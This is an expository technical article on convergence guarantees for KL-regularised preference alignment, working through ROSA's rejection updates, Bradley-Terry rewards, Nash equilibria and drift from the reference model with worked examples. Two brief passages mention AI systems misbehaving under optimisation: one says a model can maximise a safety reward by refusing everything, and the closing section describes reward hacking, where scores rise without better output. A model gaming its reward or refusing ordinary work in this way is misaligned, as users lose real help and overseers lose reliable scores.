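# Convergence guarantees for interactive preference alignment with KL-regularised updates, and the limits of accumulated feedback

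## What does it mean for a model to converge to what its user wants?

Given a text prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible text response y, then draws one response according to those probabilities. This probability distribution is the model's policy, written π. Preference alignment means changing the policy so that responses people like become more probable. It is interactive when the change is repeated, each time in reaction to people's judgements of what the model has just produced. A convergence guarantee is a theorem stating that, under certain assumptions, this repeated process brings the policy ever closer to a target policy π*, and often also how fast.

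A convergence proof needs a mathematical definition of "what the user wants." Researchers have used at least three definitions, and a policy that satisfies one can still be far from satisfying the others.

### Answer, feedback, update

In all the methods, the model answers, somebody reacts, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters in response. This cycle runs on two very different scales.

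The smaller scale is a single conversation. In *Test-Time Policy Adaptation for Enhanced Multi-Turn Interactions with LLMs*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced a method called ROSA. A user poses a task, the model responds, and the user's reaction becomes a score of +1 for success or −1 for failure. The process ends if the model succeeds; otherwise, ROSA adjusts a small subset of the model's parameters and the model tries the same task again. In their main tests, on problems with checkable answers, they allowed ten turns per problem and undid all the parameter changes before the next problem.

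The larger scale is training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual pipeline for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on good examples, have it write pairs of responses to many prompts, and ask human labellers which response in each pair they prefer. They use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which scores any response, and then train the language model, called the policy, to score well. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi et al., 2026) distinguishes offline versions, which use one dataset collected in advance, from online versions, in which the current policy adds new pairs to the dataset in every round.

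The word "user" refers to one person in a conversation but to a population of labellers in training. The person in a conversation has one task and judges one response at a time. The labellers may disagree with each other, and one policy has to serve them all.

### Measuring the distance between two policies

Most of the theorems measure distance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over responses it is

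D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) ),

the average under P of the logarithm of P/Q. It is zero when P and Q agree and positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping P and Q changes the value.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. The target P gives each of them probability 0.5, and the model's policy Q gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, D(P‖Q) is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. In the other direction, D(Q‖P) is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), about 0.37. The gap widens as Q becomes more lopsided:

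| Policy Q | D(P‖Q), target first | D(Q‖P), policy first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 1 and 0 | infinite | 0.69 |

When the target comes first, the divergence places no upper limit on the penalty for neglecting responses that the target uses. When the policy comes first, a dropped response adds nothing to the sum, as *TMPO* (2026), a paper on aligning diffusion models, points out. A policy can therefore settle on one of the responses to which the target gives high probability and incur only a modest penalty. The policy-first direction heavily penalises putting probability on responses that the target excludes.

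The order of the arguments in the KL divergence matters when the target rules out some responses entirely. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, considers a target that contains only correct answers. An ordinary language model gives every possible text some probability, including wrong answers, so D(π‖π*) is infinite however good the model is. D(π*‖π) stays finite, so a theorem about such a target must use that order.

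*TMPO* uses Pinsker's inequality to give a small divergence a concrete meaning. If the KL divergence between the policy and the target is D, the probabilities they assign to any response differ by at most √(D/2). A divergence of 0.02 therefore keeps every response's probability within ten percentage points of its probability under the target.

### The regularised objective and its solution

Feedback enters the mathematics as a reward r(y), a number that is higher for better responses. The obvious aim would be to make the expected reward as large as possible, but a policy that does only this tends to go wrong. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of a reward for safety, which a model can maximise by declining to answer anything. Rafailov and colleagues add that a learned reward model is accurate only near the kind of text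 it was fitted on. The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref:

J(π) = E[ r(y) ] − β D(π‖π_ref),

with the expectation taken over responses drawn from π. The KL coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty, and a small β allows large changes. Notation varies enough to mislead. Xiong and colleagues write η for this coefficient, while Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, write η for its inverse, so a large η means a strong penalty in one paper and a weak one in the other.

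The best policy for this objective has an exact formula, and the derivation is short. For a fixed prompt, move the reward inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] ).

The expression in square brackets looks like a policy, except that its values do not add up to 1. Let Z be their sum over all responses, and divide by it:

π_β(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting this gives

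J(π) = β log Z − β D(π‖π_β).

The first term does not depend on π. The second term is zero when π equals π_β and negative otherwise, so π_β is the only maximiser. It is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

A toy example from Dymetman shows the effect. A prompt has five possible answers, to which the reference policy gives probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. The first three are correct and earn reward 1; the other two earn 0. The correct answers start with a combined probability of 50%, which the formula raises to 73% at β = 1, 88% at β = 0.5 and 99.3% at β = 0.2. Their probabilities stay in the same proportion to one another throughout. As β approaches zero, the five probabilities approach 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0 and 0, which is the reference policy with the wrong answers removed and the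 rest rescaled to sum to 1.

Under this formula, only differences in reward affect the policy, because a constant added to every reward cancels in Z. The effect of a difference is exponential. When β is 0.05, a reward gap of 0.1 between two responses multiplies their odds by about 7. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) concludes that errors which look minor in the reward model can become large in the policy. A response with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero whatever its reward, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats the formula as a generalised Bayes update, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(reward/β) in place of the likelihood.

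In practice, training does not produce π_β exactly, because computing Z means summing over every possible text, and a network with a limited number of parameters may be unable to represent π_β. Many theorems nevertheless assume an exact update, after which the policy equals this closed-form solution. The approximation error is the gap between π_β and the policy that training actually produces.

### From comparisons to rewards

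Labellers in the training pipeline choose between responses and never state a reward. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each response has a hidden reward and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, the user is equally likely to choose either. If one response's reward is higher by 1, the user chooses it with probability 73%, and a difference of 3 raises this to 95%. Given enough comparisons, one can estimate the rewards from the observed choices.

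No number of comparisons can reveal the absolute level of the reward, because adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues prove that such a shift also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so the missing information does no harm here.

A more serious problem is that hidden rewards may not exist at all. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) constructs a population for which they do not. There are three responses and three equally common types of people. Each type has one firm preference and is otherwise indifferent: the first always prefers response 2 to response 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. A randomly chosen person then prefers 2 to 1, 1 to 3, and 3 to 2, each with probability 2/3. No rewards can match these majorities, because response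 2 would need a higher reward than 1, 1 a higher reward than 3, and 3 a higher reward than 2. The cycle appears only when the types are pooled, since each type has just one firm preference.

### Three targets

Wei and colleagues define the ideal policy for a given prompt as any distribution that puts all its probability on the acceptable set, which contains the responses the user would accept. If the set has at least two members, infinitely many distributions qualify, including one that always gives the same acceptable answer and one that varies among all of them. A policy cannot converge to two different distributions at once, so a theorem about this target concerns progress towards the set. The qualifying distribution nearest to the current policy π is π itself with the unacceptable responses removed. Its divergence from π is −log π(acceptable set), which depends only on the total probability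 π gives to acceptable responses. The divergence is 0.69 when the model gives acceptable answers half the time and 0.11 when it does so nine times in ten.

**The reweighted policy for the true reward.** If the Bradley-Terry model holds, people's choices reflect a true reward, and the closed-form solution for that reward, π*, is a natural target. Xiong and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both adopt it. Unlike the first target, it is unique, but it is a compromise because its definition includes β and the reference policy. In Dymetman's toy case with β = 1, the target gives wrong answers 27% of the time, so a model that converged to it perfectly would too. A theorem can therefore guarantee convergence to π* while the user remains dissatisfied, to a degree that depends on β.

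**The equilibrium of a preference game.** The third target uses only the probability that a person prefers one response to another, so it needs no hidden rewards. In this game, two players each choose a policy, and each policy produces a response to the same prompt. A randomly chosen person picks the better response, and each player wants to win as often as possible. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies where neither player can win more often by switching alone. Because the game treats both players alike, they can both use the same policy at equilibrium, and no other policy beats it more than half the time.

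In the cyclic example, the equilibrium gives each of the three responses probability 1/3. Always giving response 1 would lose to a player who always gives response 2. Munos and colleagues compare this equilibrium with reward maximisation when the three types are not quite equally common. A fitted reward model ranks response 1 highest if the first type is slightly rarer and response 2 highest if it is slightly more common, and the reward-maximising policy gives only the top-ranked response. The equilibrium shifts by a small amount in either case. The difference is greatest without a KL penalty, since the reweighted policy also changes gradually when β is above zero.

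The game has a regularised version too, in which each player pays β times the KL divergence of their policy from π_ref. Munos and colleagues prove that it has exactly one equilibrium. That policy satisfies a formula of a familiar shape, which Wang and colleagues state as

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( P(y preferred to π*)/β ).

The chance of beating the equilibrium policy, π*, replaces the reward. Because π* appears on both sides of the equation, the equation doesn't give it directly, and algorithms have to approach it step by step.

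The second and third targets differ even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. If two responses have equal reference probabilities and a reward difference of 1, and β = 1, the reweighted policy gives the better response 73% of the time. In the game, the better response beats the other with probability 0.73. Its chance of beating any given policy is therefore only 0.23 higher than the other response's, and the equilibrium policy gives it just 56% of the time. The equilibrium figure is lower because win probabilities have a narrower range than rewards, so the same β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

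### Fixed and moving references

We have so far taken π_ref as given. In the training pipeline it is normally fixed. Rafailov et al. and Xiong et al. both measure the penalty from the fine-tuned model that preference training started with, however many rounds follow. In ROSA, Wei et al. update the reference each turn, measuring the penalty from the previous turn's model.

Repeating an exact update shows how much this changes. With a fixed reference and an unchanged reward, every repetition returns the same π_β, and the policy stays put after the first. With a moving reference each update multiplies the probabilities again, and after K updates

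π_K(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp( K r(y)/β ),

where π₀ is the policy at the start. This is what a single update with coefficient β/K would have produced. In Dymetman's toy case at β = 1, correct answers reach 73% after one update, 88% after two and 99.3% after five.

A moving reference therefore limits the size of each step but not the total distance travelled. That suits the first target, a policy that never produces unacceptable responses. The formulas for the reweighted policy and the regularised equilibrium both contain π_ref, so these make sense as targets only if π_ref stays fixed. One intermediate design is Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, which takes each step from a mixture of the current policy and a fixed reference.

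### The parts of a guarantee

A convergence guarantee has four parts: the premises under which it holds, the target policy or set of policies, the measure that defines closeness to the target, and the rate at which the model approaches it. Changing any one of these produces a different theorem. The three results below each have a different target.

| | Wei and colleagues | Wang and colleagues, Bradley-Terry case | Munos and colleagues |
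|---|---|---|---|
| Premises | Every rejected response is truly unacceptable; one prompt throughout; exact updates; finite divergence at the start | The true reward belongs to a known, finite class; the reference gives every response some probability | Known preference probabilities; exact updates of a policy stored as a plain table of probabilities |
| Target | Any distribution on the acceptable set | Reweighted policy for the true reward | Equilibrium of the regularised game |
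| Measure | D(π*‖π) | Regret | D(π*‖π) |
| Rate | A drop at each rejection, larger if the rejected response was more probable | Total regret grows polylogarithmically with the number of rounds | Divergence shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T steps |

The premises of a convergence guarantee deserve the most suspicion. Wei and colleagues state that their result does not cover a user who rejects a good answer by mistake. Many theorems about algorithms that learn from samples also require good coverage, meaning that the sampled responses represent those that matter under the target policy.

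The measures in the table guarantee different things. Regret is the shortfall in the objective, summed over rounds, against always using the target policy. By the identity J(π) = β log Z − β D(π‖π_β), the shortfall in a single round is exactly β D(π‖π_β). A regret bound for the reweighted target therefore allows a policy that has almost dropped some response the target uses, whereas D(π*‖π) grows without limit as the policy's probability of that response approaches zero. Because regret is a sum, a modest total still allows a poor policy in any one round, including the last. Munos and colleagues prove the stronger property of last-iterate convergence, meaning that the current policy itself approaches the target, so there is no need to store and average the earlier policies.

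## When does one piece of feedback bring the policy closer to the target?

A rejection shows only that the user finds one response unacceptable. In ROSA, Wei and colleagues therefore assign a reward of −1 to the rejected response and 0 to every other possible response. They put this reward into the closed-form solution of the regularised objective, with the previous turn's policy as the reference, and then update the model's parameters towards the resulting policy.

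### The update after a rejection

Call the policy before the feedback π, the policy after it π′, and the rejected response y₀. Let p = π(y₀), and let C = 1 − exp(−1/β), a number between 0 and 1. The update is

π′(y₀) = π(y₀) exp(−1/β) / Z, and π′(y) = π(y) / Z for every other response, where Z = 1 − C·p.

The update multiplies the rejected response's probability, p, by exp(−1/β), which is about 0.37 when β = 1. The probabilities then sum to Z = p·exp(−1/β) + (1 − p) = 1 − C·p, so they are all divided by Z to make them sum to 1 again. This multiplies the probability of every other response by the same factor, 1/Z.

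To see whether π′ is closer to the target π* than π was, subtract one divergence from the other. The terms that contain only π* cancel, which leaves

D(π*‖π′) − D(π*‖π) = Σ π*(y) log( π(y) / π′(y) ).

The ratio inside the logarithm is Z for every response except y₀, where it is Z·exp(1/β). The change in divergence is therefore

log(1 − C·p) + π*(y₀)/β.

If the user was right to reject y₀, the target gives it zero probability, so the second term is zero. The remaining term is negative whenever p is above zero. Since log(1 − u) is at most −u, the divergence falls by at least C·p, which is the one-step theorem of Wei and colleagues. The same bound holds for every distribution on the acceptable set, because the update multiplies the probability of every acceptable response by the same factor.

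### A worked example

Suppose β = 1 and a question has four possible answers, two wrong (W₁ and W₂) and two right (R₁ and R₂). The target is the initial policy restricted to the right answers.

| | Target | Initial policy | After rejecting W₁ | After mistakenly rejecting R₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W₁ | 0 | 0.500 | 0.269 | 0.572 |
| W₂ | 0 | 0.200 | 0.292 | 0.229 |
| R₁ | 0.667 | 0.200 | 0.292 | 0.084 |
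| R₂ | 0.333 | 0.100 | 0.146 | 0.114 |
| D(π*‖π) | | 1.204 | 0.824 | 1.735 |

Rejecting W₁ lowers the divergence by 0.380, somewhat more than the guaranteed minimum C·p of 0.316. The chance of a right answer rises from 30% to 44%. W₂ also becomes more probable, and overtakes W₁, because rejecting W₁ gives no evidence against W₂. Wei and colleagues consider the worry that single rejections might merely promote other mistakes, and reply that the freed probability goes to responses that are already plausible under the pretrained model. The formula supports this only in part, because the freed probability follows the model's existing proportions, which may favour another mistake.

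### Why confident mistakes teach most

The fall in divergence is the logarithm of 1/Z, the factor by which the update multiplies the probability of each acceptable response. Acceptable responses gain only the probability that the rejected response loses, so rejecting an improbable mistake lowers the divergence only slightly. With β = 1, rejecting a wrong answer lowers the divergence by 0.006 if the answer had probability 0.01, by 0.065 if it had probability 0.1, and by 0.84 if it had probability 0.9. One rejection can never lower the divergence by more than 1/β, however probable the mistake was.

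This is a serious limitation for long answers, because y₀ is one complete text. If a model writes an answer of 500 tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives each token a probability of 0.9, the whole text has a probability of about 10⁻²³. Rejecting that text is guaranteed to bring the policy closer to the target, but by far too little to matter. If the penalty applied to every text that reaches the same wrong conclusion, p would be the combined probability of those texts, the same proof would apply, and the gain would be substantial. ROSA's formula penalises only the exact text, so any larger effect has to come from parameter changes that also affect similar texts, and the theorem does not cover that effect.

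### The condition for any reward

Feedback can also be a graded score, or a reward model's estimate for every possible response. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the same kind of update to any signal that scores responses, such as a reward or a win rate. It identifies the update as one step of entropic mirror descent, an optimisation method that measures the size of its steps by KL divergence.

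Let r be any estimated reward, accurate or not. The update multiplies each probability by exp(r(y)/β) and divides by Z, which is now the average of exp(r/β) under the current policy. The subtraction used for a single rejection gives a change in divergence of

log E_π[exp(r/β)] − E_π*[r]/β,

where the subscript names the policy over which to take the average. The update therefore brings the policy closer to the target exactly when

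E_π*[r] > β log E_π[exp(r/β)].

The left side is the target's average score under the estimated reward r. The right side is β log Z, the highest value of the regularised objective with π as the reference. The policy π′ reaches this value. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) states this identity, the Donsker-Varadhan formula, for general probability distributions, and *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) writes it with β as the inverse of the KL coefficient. An update helps if the target's average score on r is higher than the updated policy's average score minus its KL penalty for moving away from π.

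Keeping the current policy incurs no penalty, so the right side is at least the current policy's expected reward. Feedback can therefore help only if the target has a higher expected reward than the current policy, and even then the update can overshoot. Suppose the policy gives two responses probability 0.5 each, the target gives them 0.6 and 0.4, and r is 1 for the first response and 0 for the second. The reward correctly favours the first response, but with β = 1 the update raises its probability to 0.73 and the divergence doubles from 0.020 to 0.040. With β = 4, the probability rises to 0.56 and the divergence falls.

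A large enough β prevents overshooting if the target's expected reward is higher than the current policy's. Let g be the target's expected reward minus the current policy's, and let R be the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. By Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound on averages of exponentials, if g is positive, any β above R²/(8g) guarantees that the update brings the policy closer to the target. In the example, that threshold is 1.25. If g is zero or negative, the update doesn't bring the policy closer for any β.

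### Approval and partial credit

No equally general theorem holds for approval, because approving an answer can raise its probability above the target. For example, a policy might give two right answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 and a wrong one 0.1, where the target is again the initial policy restricted to right answers. If the user approves the first right answer and β = 1, its probability rises to 0.80. The total for right answers rises from 90% to 95%, but the divergence from the target also rises, from 0.105 to 0.147, because the update takes probability from the second right answer as well as the wrong one.

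An earlier version of the ROSA paper claimed to prove that an approved response reduces the divergence by at least π*(y)/β. In this example, the reduction would be at least 0.667, which is impossible because the divergence starts at 0.105 and cannot become negative. The proof assumed both that the reward was +1 and that Z was at most 1, but Z is at most 1 only for rejections. The current version limits the theorem to reliable rejections.

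Wei and colleagues also tried a five-level marking scheme that gives partial credit to some wrong answers. It awards +0.5 to an essentially correct method with a local slip, such as a solution that correctly derives 2, 3 and 4 but then writes down 2, 3 and 5. If the target contains only correct final answers, its expected reward from this feedback is zero, while the right side of the condition is positive. The exact update therefore always moves the policy away from the target. In their tests on mathematics problems, however, a policy trained with this scheme solved slightly more problems than one trained with plain scores of +1 and −1 (51.8% against 50.2%). A likely explanation is that a parameter change that favours a nearly correct solution also makes the corrected solution more likely.

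### What a mistaken rejection costs

When the user rejects an answer to which the target gives positive probability, the term π*(y₀)/β is positive. In the worked example, rejecting R₁ by mistake adds 0.667 to the divergence and the rescaling subtracts 0.135, so the divergence rises from 1.204 to about 1.735. Most of the increase comes from the fall in the total probability of right answers, from 30% to 20%. The rest comes from a change in their proportions. The target gives R₁ twice the probability of R₂, but the updated policy gives R₂ a higher probability than R₁. Correct rejections never cause this distortion, because they don't change the proportions among acceptable answers.

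If the user then rejects W₁, the divergence falls to 1.286, which is still above its starting value, so one correct rejection does not undo the mistake. The order of the two rejections does not matter because exact updates only multiply probabilities.

Rejecting an answer that the target sometimes gives can still help if the policy gives it far too often. By the general condition, the rejection helps whenever π*(y₀) is below −β log(1 − C·p). With p = 0.5 and β = 1, this threshold is 0.38, so the rejection is useful if the target gives the answer a probability of 0.3 and harmful if it gives 0.45.

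The KL coefficient affects correct and mistaken rejections very differently. The table applies three values of β to the worked example.

| β | C | Change after correctly rejecting W₁ | Change after mistakenly rejecting R₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.98 | −0.68 | +2.45 |
| 1 | 0.63 | −0.38 | +0.53 |
| 4 | 0.22 | −0.12 | +0.12 |

As β shrinks, the benefit of a correct rejection levels off. At best the update removes the wrong answer entirely, which for W₁ lowers the divergence by 0.69. The harm from a mistake grows in proportion to 1/β, without limit. Unreliable feedback is therefore a reason to prefer a larger β, separate from the trade-off between fast learning and approximation error that Wei and colleagues describe.

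Their experiment on β could hardly have revealed this, because mistaken rejections must have been rare. It used mathematics problems, and a program compared each final answer with the known solution. They varied β from 0.25 to 1.75 and found that smaller values often brought faster early gains, but all settings reached similar accuracy after ten turns.

### The premises

Reliable rejection is the premise most likely to fail in real conversations. *Words & Weights* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes users' feedback as frequently vague, noisy, incomplete or even partly incorrect. The follow-up method, ROSA2, keeps the same reweighting formula but first rewrites the user's comment as a clearer instruction and derives the reward from the conversation so far. This may well reduce mistakes, but the derived reward now has to be right. If it penalises an acceptable response, the setback is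 the same π*(y₀)/β.

The proof also assumes one fixed prompt, since both divergences are defined for the same question x. In the main ROSA tests, each turn lengthens the prompt with the failed response and a message such as "Wrong answer, please rethink and try another way of thinking!" The model then draws its next response from its distribution for this longer prompt. The theorem guarantees progress only on the original question, and the proof does not connect the model's distribution for that question to its distribution for the longer prompt.

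The initial divergence must be finite, so the policy must give some probability to every response the target uses. Language models formally meet this condition, but a finite divergence can still be very large. If acceptable responses start with a combined probability of one in a million, the divergence is at least 13.8, and with β = 1 even a perfectly chosen rejection reduces it by less than 1.

Finally, the theorem assumes an exact update. ROSA computes its parameter change with a linear approximation, so the real policy generally misses π′. A correct rejection is therefore certain to help only if the exact update would reduce the divergence by more than the approximation error.

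## How do the gains add up over many turns?

A conversation with several rejections produces a sequence of policies π₀, π₁, π₂ and so on, each the exact update of the one before. Let y_k be the response that the user rejects at turn k, and let p_k = π_{k−1}(y_k) be its probability just before the rejection. The divergence after K turns is the starting divergence plus all the changes along the way:

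D(π*‖π_K) = D(π*‖π₀) + Σ [ D(π*‖π_k) − D(π*‖π_{k−1}) ], summed over k = 1, …, K.

Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. Each intermediate divergence appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. Since a correct rejection lowers the divergence by at least C·p_k, each bracket is at most −C·p_k. Writing D₀ for the starting divergence gives the cumulative bound of Wei and colleagues:

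D(π*‖π_K) ≤ D₀ − C (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K).

The premises of the one-step theorem must hold at every turn, so all K rejections must be correct. But the bound needs no assumption about how the mistakes arise, so they may repeat, depend on one another or come in the least helpful order.

### Three rejections in a row

In the four-answer example, the wrong answer W₁ started with probability 0.5, the wrong answer W₂ with 0.2, and the two right answers together with 0.3. Suppose β = 1 and the user rejects W₁, then W₂, then W₁ again.

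| | W₁ | W₂ | Right answers | Divergence | Cumulative bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.200 | 30% | 1.204 | |
| After rejecting W₁ | 0.269 | 0.292 | 44% | 0.824 | 0.888 |
| After rejecting W₂ | 0.330 | 0.132 | 54% | 0.620 | 0.703 |
| After rejecting W₁ again | 0.153 | 0.167 | 68% | 0.386 | 0.495 |

The second rejection makes W₁ the more probable mistake again, because W₁ receives part of the probability that W₂ loses. A model can therefore return to an answer the user has already rejected, even when every update is exact. The right answers still become more probable at each turn.

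The target is the initial policy restricted to right answers, so the chance of a right answer is exp(−divergence). The divergence bound of 0.495 after three turns guarantees a chance of at least 61%, and the actual chance is 68%. The gap comes from replacing log(1 − C·p) with −C·p at each step.

### A budget for rejected probability

A KL divergence cannot be negative. The total reduction therefore cannot exceed D₀, and the bound becomes a limit on the rejected probabilities themselves:

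p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K ≤ D₀/C.

In the example, the limit is 1.204/0.632, or 1.90, and the three rejections account for 1.12 of it. The limit depends on how likely the model was to give an acceptable response at the start. If that probability were one in a million, the limit would be about 22 at β = 1.

The budget of 1.90 limits the sum of the rejected probabilities, so the model can make more than one or two mistakes. The sum can stay within the budget over any number of mistakes if the probabilities are small enough. If the user keeps rejecting W₁ and W₂ in turn, the rejected probabilities are 0.50, 0.29, 0.33, 0.17, 0.17, 0.08 and 0.07, which add up to 1.61. An eighth rejection would still fit, and so would a hundredth, because each would use less of the budget.

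### A conditional number of turns

To turn the budget into a number of turns, one needs a minimum for the rejected probabilities. Suppose every rejected response had a probability of at least p_min at the moment of rejection. The divergence then falls by at least C·p_min per turn, so it reaches a chosen level η after at most

(D₀ − η) / (C·p_min)

rejections, rounded up. Wei and colleagues derive this count and warn that it is no unconditional guarantee, for two reasons: the minimum need not persist, and the conversation can end early because the model succeeds.

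The example illustrates the first reason. For a target of a 90% chance of a right answer, η is 0.105. With alternating rejections, the model reaches this target at the seventh rejection. The least probable of the seven rejected responses had a probability of 0.074, and with this value the formula gives 24 turns. This is an overestimate because the formula uses the smallest gain for every rejection. The user also could not make 24 rejections of responses at least this probable, because after the seventh the two wrong answers have a combined probability of only 6%.

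In that case the minimum fails because the model is now mostly right. It can also fail while the model is still mostly wrong, if the errors are spread over many different responses. The condition "every rejected response had probability at least p_min" does not distinguish between these situations, and nobody can check it before the conversation.

The second reason is that a long run of rejections happens only when a conversation goes badly. If the model draws each answer from its current policy, the chance of three failures in a row in the example is 19%, compared with 34% without any updates. The cumulative bound describes the policy in that 19% of conversations. In the others, a right answer arrives before the third rejection.

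### Errors spread over many responses

Suppose the chance of a right answer is still 30%, but the remaining 70% is divided equally among 7,000 wrong answers, so that each wrong answer has a probability of 0.0001. The starting divergence is still 1.204 and the budget is still 1.90. One rejection now lowers the divergence by about 0.00006. Ten rejections lower it by about 0.0006, which raises the chance of a right answer from 30% to 30.02%.

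To reach 50%, the user would have to reject about 6,300 different wrong answers. Reducing the KL coefficient β hardly helps. Even if β were so small that each rejection removed the rejected answer completely, ten rejections would lower the divergence by only 0.001. The feedback contains too little information, because rejecting one answer in 7,000 indicates nothing about the other 6,999.

Wei and colleagues concede that diffuse, low-probability failures "may yield smaller gains", but this understates the difficulty for long texts. If the exact text of a 500-token answer has a probability of about 10⁻²³, lowering the divergence by just 0.01 would take about 10²¹ rejections. There are also far more than 7,000 ways to write a wrong solution, because each rewording is a different text. The theorem still holds for such answers, but ten turns of feedback use almost none of the budget, so any noticeable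 improvement has to come from how the parameter changes affect similar texts.

### Where the argument comes from

This proof method is decades older than language models. Kivinen and Warmuth (1997), in *Exponentiated Gradient versus Gradient Descent for Linear Predictors*, credit it to Nick Littlestone's analysis of Winnow, a 1980s algorithm that learns to classify examples by scaling its weights up or down after each mistake. *Privately Learning Decision Lists and a Differentially Private Winnow* (2026) contains a modern version. The proof tracks the KL divergence from a target set of weights to the current weights, shows that every update lowers it by at least a fixed amount, and adds up the reductions. Since the divergence cannot become negative, the number of updates is at most the starting divergence divided by that fixed amount.

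Unlike the ROSA bound, this limits the number of mistakes, because it also assumes a margin, meaning that the target weights classify every example correctly with some room to spare. The margin depends only on the problem and stays fixed during learning, so it guarantees a minimum gain from every mistake. In Wei and colleagues' turn count, p_min has the same role, but it depends on the current policy and can shrink from one turn to the next.

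Kivinen and Warmuth developed exponentiated gradient, an algorithm that predicts numbers from a weighted sum of inputs. To keep what it has learned from earlier examples while correcting the latest error, it chooses new weights that approximately minimise the KL divergence from the old weights plus a multiple of the prediction error. The result is a multiplicative update followed by rescaling, as in the closed-form solution for policies. They stress that the divergence is used both to derive the update and, in the proof, to measure progress towards a comparison vector. ROSA uses it in the same two ways. Its penalty is D(π‖π_{k−1}), with the new policy first, while the measure of progress in its theorem is D(π*‖π_k), with the target first.

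Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, applied multiplicative weights to repeated games. In each round a learner assigns probabilities to n options, an opponent makes a move, and the learner then sees the loss that every option would have incurred, a number between 0 and 1. The algorithm multiplies each option's weight by b^loss, where b is a constant between 0 and 1. Starting from equal weights, the learner's total expected loss is at most

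[ log(1/b) / (1 − b) ] × (total loss of the best fixed strategy) + log n / (1 − b).

The opponent may choose each move after seeing the learner's probabilities.

Wei and colleagues' bound is almost a special case. Let the options be possible responses, let the rejected response have a loss of 1 and all others a loss of 0, and set b = exp(−1/β), so that 1 − b = C. If all rejections are correct, an acceptable response never incurs a loss, so the first term is zero. The second term is D₀/C, because its log n is the divergence between certainty about one option and equal weights on all n options. The telescoping proof extends this to any starting policy.

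The two results differ in how much the learner finds out per round. Freund and Schapire's learner sees the loss of every option. When a loss of 1 means a mistake, the expected loss in a round is the learner's total probability of being wrong, and the sum over rounds is the expected number of mistakes. If a program graded all of the roughly 7,003 possible answers at every turn, instead of one, the first update would lower the divergence by 0.58, and the expected number of mistakes over any number of turns would be at most 1.90. A user who judges a single response supplies only one of these grades, so each turn adds only that response's probability to the sum.

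### Accumulated drift from the original model

Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, prove that K exact updates with a moving reference and an unchanged reward equal one update with coefficient β/K. In a conversation the feedback r_k differs from turn to turn, but the factors combine in the same way:

π_K(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp( [r₁(y) + … + r_K(y)] / β ).

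The whole conversation therefore has the same effect as reweighting the original model once by the summed feedback. In the four-answer example, the feedback sums to −2 for W₁, −1 for W₂ and 0 for the right answers, and reweighting by these sums gives the last row of the table.

In the example, the three updates have divergences D(π_k‖π_{k−1}) of 0.111, 0.072 and 0.081, which add up to 0.264. The divergence D(π₃‖π₀) between the final policy and the original model is larger, at 0.345. This can happen because KL divergence, unlike an ordinary distance, does not satisfy the triangle inequality. The sum of the per-turn divergences is therefore not an upper limit on the drift.

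Correct rejections can at most remove all unacceptable responses, which leaves the original policy restricted to the acceptable set. D(π_K‖π₀) therefore never exceeds −log π₀(acceptable set), which is 1.204 in the example. This limit comes from the correctness of the feedback, not from the KL penalty.

With a flawed reward, the drift can be much larger. For example, a reward model might mistakenly score one bad response 1 point above all others, when the original model gives that response a probability of one in a million. With a fixed reference and β = 1, exact updates raise the probability to 2.7 in a million and leave it there. With a moving reference, each update multiplies the odds by 2.7, even with the full KL penalty applied, and after fourteen updates the model gives the bad response 55% of the time.

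*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) describes the same accumulation over training epochs in image generators and links it to reward hacking, in which a model's score rises without its output improving to match.

Moving the reference still does more than lower β. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two training schedules that have the same optimal policy in every iteration. One resets the reference to the latest policy, and the other keeps the original reference but divides β by the iteration number. The second did better than a constant β but worse than the resets. The paper's explanation is that a reset keeps the policy near the region where the reward model proved reliable in the previous iteration, which a falling β does not ensure. The two schedules are equivalent only if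 every iteration reaches its optimum, and real training can stop well short of that.

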